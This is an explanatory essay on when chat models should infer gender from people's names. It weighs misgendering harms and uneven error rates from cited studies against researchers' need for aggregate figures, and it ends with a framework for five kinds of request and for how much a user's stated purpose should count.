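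When a model classifies people by name, country is an obvious variable to weight by. Suppose a study covers 1,000 authors from each of two countries. The model labels 900 authors from the first country, of whom 40% are women, and 100 from the second, of whom 20% are women. Women make up 38% of all labelled authors, but weighting the two countries equally lowers the estimate to 30%. The weighted estimate is correct if, within each country, the share of women is the same among labelled and unlabelled authors.

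That assumption fails if, for example, women's names in the second country are harder to classify than men's. Haiku's labels had a similar problem, because whether a voter's label was missing depended on age, even among voters of the same race. Weighting the labelled voters by race would therefore not have corrected the age gap. Some models can handle such cases, but they need some information about the unlabelled people, such as a hand-checked sample.

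## Whether a model should decline to infer gender

Missing labels can bias a study, which is a reason for a chat model to answer. But some scholars argue that nobody should infer a person's gender from a name. Their argument has four premises: a name doesn't reveal gender, a wrong label harms the person named, errors affect some groups more than others, and a widely used model repeats its errors on a large scale.

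### The case for declining

Parents usually choose a first name before their child can say anything about gender. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, add that a name's associations vary between countries and change over time, and that some adults choose a new name. In *The Misgendering Machines*, a paper on software that infers gender from faces, Keyes (2018) goes further and argues that people's knowledge of themselves determines their gender, so software that assigns people a gender without their consent can never truly include trans people. If that is right, more data can't solve the problem for either faces or names.

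The first premise, that only the person can settle their gender, rules out certainty but not a useful estimate. Pollsters likewise estimate votes that only the voters can decide. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, compared four tools' labels with self-reports from a survey of 19,924 social scientists. Genderize.io was wrong about 4.6% of the people it labelled.

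The second premise is about misgendering, or treating someone as a gender they are not. Keyes cites research that links misgendering to effects on self-esteem and a stronger sense of stigma, and describes how software could misgender people. A billboard might show a trans man adverts for dresses, or a camera at a bathroom door might send a guard after a trans woman. Lockhart and colleagues cite evidence that people find misgendering more harmful when it comes from an algorithm than from a human.

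In these examples, the person experiences the result, which doesn't happen if a researcher only adds up labels in a private file and then deletes them. Lockhart and colleagues reply that classifying people without their knowledge still extends a long history of institutions controlling people through gender categories. Private files also don't always stay private. Gautam and colleagues describe a published list of language-processing researchers with a binary gender label for each. Other researchers still use it, although it misgenders some people and lists some under names they have given up. The premise is strongest when someone publishes a label or acts on it, and weaker when the label only contributes to a total.

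Lockhart and colleagues provide the main evidence that errors fall unevenly. The table shows how often genderize.io misgendered different groups in their survey.

| Group | Misgendered |
|---|---|
| Everyone labelled | 4.6% |
| Chinese men | 13% |
| Chinese women | 43% |
| Transgender people | 57% |
| Non-binary people | 100% |

These rates leave out anyone for whom the tool returned no gender. According to Pipal and colleagues, Genderize.io was the best of the four tools for Chinese women, and the others misgendered up to 76% of them. All four tools could return only "male" or "female", so they misclassified all 139 non-binary respondents.

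The missing category also explains most of the errors for transgender people. About 55 of the 97 transgender respondents (57%) were mislabeled, and 92% of those 55 were also non-binary. Of the roughly 46 transgender respondents who weren't non-binary, only about four were mislabeled. Better predictions would help Chinese women, but not people whose gender isn't among the possible answers.

Uneven errors are a reason for a model to answer "Unknown" for names it often gets wrong, not to refuse to label Elizabeth. Lockhart and colleagues suggest using name-based inference only for groups where it is accurate. This doesn't help a non-binary person called Elizabeth, and it can leave many names unlabelled. In Pipal and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided many wrong labels but left out most of the women's names. It labelled only 10.4% of the mostly female Chinese names as female, compared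 with 61.6% for genderize.io. When it did answer "female", it matched the majority gender 91.7% of the time, compared with 69.2% for genderize.io.

A popular model's wrong guess matters more than a colleague's because the model may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks about a name. Studies that use the model will then share its errors, so combining their results won't cancel them out. On the other hand, a developer can test one model on many groups and correct it for every user, which nobody can do for thousands of human coders. This helps only if the developer runs the tests and publishes the error rates by group, as Lockhart and colleagues recommend for name-to-gender tools.

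### The case for answering

The claim that most people called Marius are men describes a naming custom, and it remains true even if a particular Marius is a woman. Gautam and colleagues call it unacceptable to infer anyone's identity from a name, but they accept research showing that models associate Marius with "he". Lockhart and colleagues accept inference when the study is about how others perceive people. For example, a researcher studying whether reviewers are harder on papers by women needs to know which names reviewers read as female.

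However, users often turn a claim about how a name is customarily used into a claim about individuals. In an example from Lockhart and colleagues, 77% of the people named Leslie in a reference dataset are women, but a researcher may label every Leslie a woman. A model can make this less likely by giving the percentage along with the label, but it can't control what the user does with them.

Research on inequality also needs figures for groups. You et al. say that a predicted gender doesn't reflect a person's true identity but is often useful in aggregate. Lockhart and colleagues likewise prefer group totals to individual labels, because a survey of part of the group can show how far off the total is. In their sample, the tools counted too many men, too few women and no non-binary people. Readers who know about these errors can allow for them when interpreting the total.

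Gautam and colleagues reject even this use. They hold that researchers can't get trustworthy evidence about gender in a field from papers by people named Madeleine and Marius without asking those people, and that a good cause doesn't excuse guessing. But many authors won't answer, and those who have died can't. When Lockhart and colleagues emailed 139,882 authors, only 14% took the survey. A survey with so few responses may estimate women's share no better than an imperfect method based on names. Researchers can use both, inferring gender from names for everyone and using a survey to measure the error.

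Another argument for answering is that genderize.io and similar tools will label a name even if a chat model won't, so a refusal may prevent very little. It may even lead to more errors, since Gemini was right more often than genderize.io on the Chinese names that both had labelled. This argument applies only when a substitute exists. Genderize.io returns "male" or "female", for example, but doesn't guess whether someone is transgender. A chat model is also easier to use than a programming interface, so people who would never have set up a specialized tool may get labels from it.

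Finally, selective refusal can distort a study's findings, as it did for the age gap between Black and White voters. This is an argument specifically against inconsistent refusal, since a model that declined every name would produce no estimates to distort. Researchers need the model to apply the same standard to every name and to report which names it left out and why.

### Questions that contain no clue to gender

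In some tests, the ideal number of gender inferences is zero. Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, gave 18 models 212 everyday questions, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?", and told them to infer the gender, race and other traits of whoever had asked. The researchers had removed every question that contained a name, a pronoun or a culturally specific reference. They calculated a response rate for each trait:

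response rate = questions for which the model named a category ÷ all questions

Since the questions contained no evidence about the person, Panda and colleagues treated any answer other than "unknown" or its equivalent as a failure. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 answered nearly 100% of the questions, while GPT-5 almost always abstained. Most models guessed "male" more often than "female". When a new prompt encouraged abstention, the models almost stopped guessing gender.

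The original prompt instructed the models to infer these traits, which partly explains the high rates. A separate test measured whether the models' guesses about gender affected ordinary answers. When a question didn't state the user's gender, three models gave answers closer in meaning to those they gave users of the guessed gender than to those they gave users of the other gender. The differences were small, but they suggest that an unrequested guess can influence the advice a user gets.

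A request to classify a name differs from the questions Panda and colleagues used, because a name is evidence of gender. They removed names from their questions for that reason. With a target of zero gendered answers, a model would have to withhold a label even for Elizabeth. A name that women and men share equally doesn't indicate gender, which supports answering "Unknown".

The user has also asked for the inference, unlike someone who asks about a cruise. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), a study of models that process speech, considers demographic information appropriate to use only when a user explicitly requests it. In that study, the information comes from the user's own voice. When a user asks a chat model to classify Robin Lee, the inference is about Robin, who hasn't agreed to it, so an objection remains even though the user made an explicit request.

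Declining to label gender doesn't stop a name from influencing a model's other answers. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names. In 300,000 responses, the names' gender affected the choice more than their age, popularity or race did. *Ethical Considerations of Large Language Models in Game Playing* (2025) found that models playing Werewolf, a party game with hidden roles, could infer players' gender from their first names. A developer who wants a model to treat people equally has to test how names affect its answers, even if it never states a gender.

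### Five requests

The two cases have different force for different requests. The table gives a suitable response to each of five requests, with an invented example.

| Request | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting a stranger at an airport | A label with a probability | "Probably a man, about 95%." |
| Addressing a letter | Advice to avoid the guess or ask | "Write 'Dear Robin Lee'." |
| Counting women among authors | Labels or probabilities, and "Unknown" for ambiguous names | "Elizabeth: female. Robin: Unknown." |
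| Sorting job applicants | A refusal, with advice to ask | "I won't sort applicants by gender. For monitoring, ask them on a separate form." |
| Guessing whether a named person is transgender | A refusal | "A name can't show that, and I won't guess." |

A rough guess is useful to someone meeting a stranger at an airport, and a mistake does little harm. The user may look at the wrong people for a minute, but nobody records the guess or uses it to make a decision about the traveller. If the model gives a probability, the user also knows not to rule anyone out. If the name is ambiguous, the model can answer "Unknown" and suggest holding up a sign with the traveller's name.

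A letter with the wrong "Mr" or "Ms" goes to the person it misgenders, and the writer can easily avoid the mistake by using the person's full name.

A European court case supports the same approach. The French rail company SNCF Connect required customers to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when they bought a ticket online. *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), a summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union, reports the court's ruling that collecting titles is not objectively indispensable, particularly when the purpose is to personalize commercial messages. The case was about requiring a title, not guessing one, but a company that can write to customers without a title doesn't need to guess it. In a language where the greeting depends on gender, the model can give a probability and suggest asking the customer.

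Counting the women among a group of authors is the request with the strongest case for labels, because the researcher needs a total and often can't ask everyone. The model should apply the same threshold for assigning a label to every name. Lockhart and colleagues recommend that name-to-gender tools separate names with little or no data from names with plenty of data but a mix of genders, instead of marking both "unknown". A chat model could do the same. A researcher might resolve a rare name with another source, but more data about a mixed-gender name like Robin won't settle the gender of a particular person.

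Gautam and colleagues would still object that the authors didn't agree to be classified. Their objection is weaker if the researcher publishes only totals, keeps the individual labels private, reports that the categories leave out non-binary people and checks a sample against self-reports, and stronger if the researcher puts a gender next to each author's name on a public website.

When a model sorts job applicants, a gender label can make someone miss out on a job, and the employer can ask applicants their gender directly. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2024), audited AI recruitment tools and found that some let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Other tools inferred gender and ethnicity from names, and the regulator told their providers to collect accurate information instead.

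Recruitment tools have used inferred gender both to find candidates and to check for bias. The ICO's *AI in recruitment outcomes report* describes tools that used it, among other traits, to find candidates who would make a workforce more diverse. Cloisters' *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO’s recent audit outcomes report* quotes the ICO's finding that several providers predicted gender, often from names, to monitor their tools for bias. Neither purpose makes the inference more accurate, and applicants can instead state their gender on a voluntary form that recruiters never see.

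An auditor might instead want to know whether a recruitment tool scores applications with female-sounding names lower. The auditor can submit invented applications that differ only in the name. A chat model can reasonably label those names by gender, because the test measures how the tool responds to them and there are no real applicants to misgender.

**Guessing whether someone is transgender.** A name is very poor evidence of this. According to a survey that Gautam and colleagues cite, half of the gender-nonconforming respondents who changed their name chose a gender-neutral one, but many other people have such names too. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of a population is transgender, and that 50% of transgender people and 5% of everyone else have a gender-neutral name. The probability that someone with a gender-neutral name is transgender is then

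(0.01 × 0.50) ÷ (0.01 × 0.50 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 9%

A user who assumed that everyone with a gender-neutral name was transgender would be wrong in about ten out of eleven cases and would miss half of the transgender people.

Better evidence wouldn't make the request acceptable, because a correct guess can be more harmful than a wrong one. It could reveal something the person has kept private and expose them to the discrimination and violence that Keyes describes. Answering "unknown" would be accurate but too weak, because it implies that the model would answer if it had more information. Researchers who study transgender people can ask them, as Lockhart and colleagues did with a separate survey question. If a public figure has said publicly that they are transgender, the model can report that, because it involves no guessing.

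### How much a stated purpose should count

A user's stated purpose helps a model choose a useful kind of answer. Someone who says "I'm writing to Robin" needs a greeting, while someone who says "I'm counting authors" needs labels. The model can use the stated purpose without being able to check it, because a user who lies about wanting a greeting mostly wastes their own time.

It is harder to decide whether a purpose should unlock an answer that the model would otherwise withhold. Suppose a share *h* of the people who give a certain reason are honest. Answering does *B* units of good for each honest user and *D* units of harm for each dishonest one. On average, answering does more good than harm if

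*hB* > (1 − *h*)*D*

If 95% of these users are honest, the model should answer unless the harm from a dishonest user (*D*) is more than 19 times the benefit to an honest one (*B*). *D* should include only the harm that the answer adds, which is usually small for an ordinary male-or-female label because a dishonest user could get the same label from genderize.io. For a guess about whether someone is transgender, *D* can be very large and *B* is close to zero, so the model should decline even if the user gives a convincing reason.

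The share of honest users can also fall over time, because if one sentence about research reliably gets an answer, people with other aims will copy it. Details of the request can be better evidence than the stated reason. A list of 10,000 authors from a journal database looks like a study, while a single full name with a home town and an employer looks like interest in one person. People can fake these details too, but it takes more effort.

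A model should believe a user who states a harmful purpose more readily than one who states a harmless purpose. Few people would falsely say that they want to send unwanted messages to women, since saying so can only make the model less willing to help. A model should therefore refuse when a user states such an aim, even if it would have labelled the same names had the user given no reason.

Ignoring honest reasons can also do harm, because researchers may lose data, switch to a less accurate tool or learn to lie. A researcher who saw only the results of the Olympic study might conclude, rightly or not, that a made-up reason works better than the truth. If many honest users reach that conclusion, stated reasons become less informative for everyone.

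When the user needs only a total, a model could provide that instead of individual labels. Lockhart and colleagues suggest that developers of name-based tools consider reporting only aggregate statistics. If five authors have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.77, 0.10 and 0.02 of being women, the model would report only the sum, an expected 2.83 women. This gives individuals limited protection, because a user could resubmit the list without one name and subtract the second total from the first to find that person's probability. The method also needs reliable probabilities, which chat models often don't provide.
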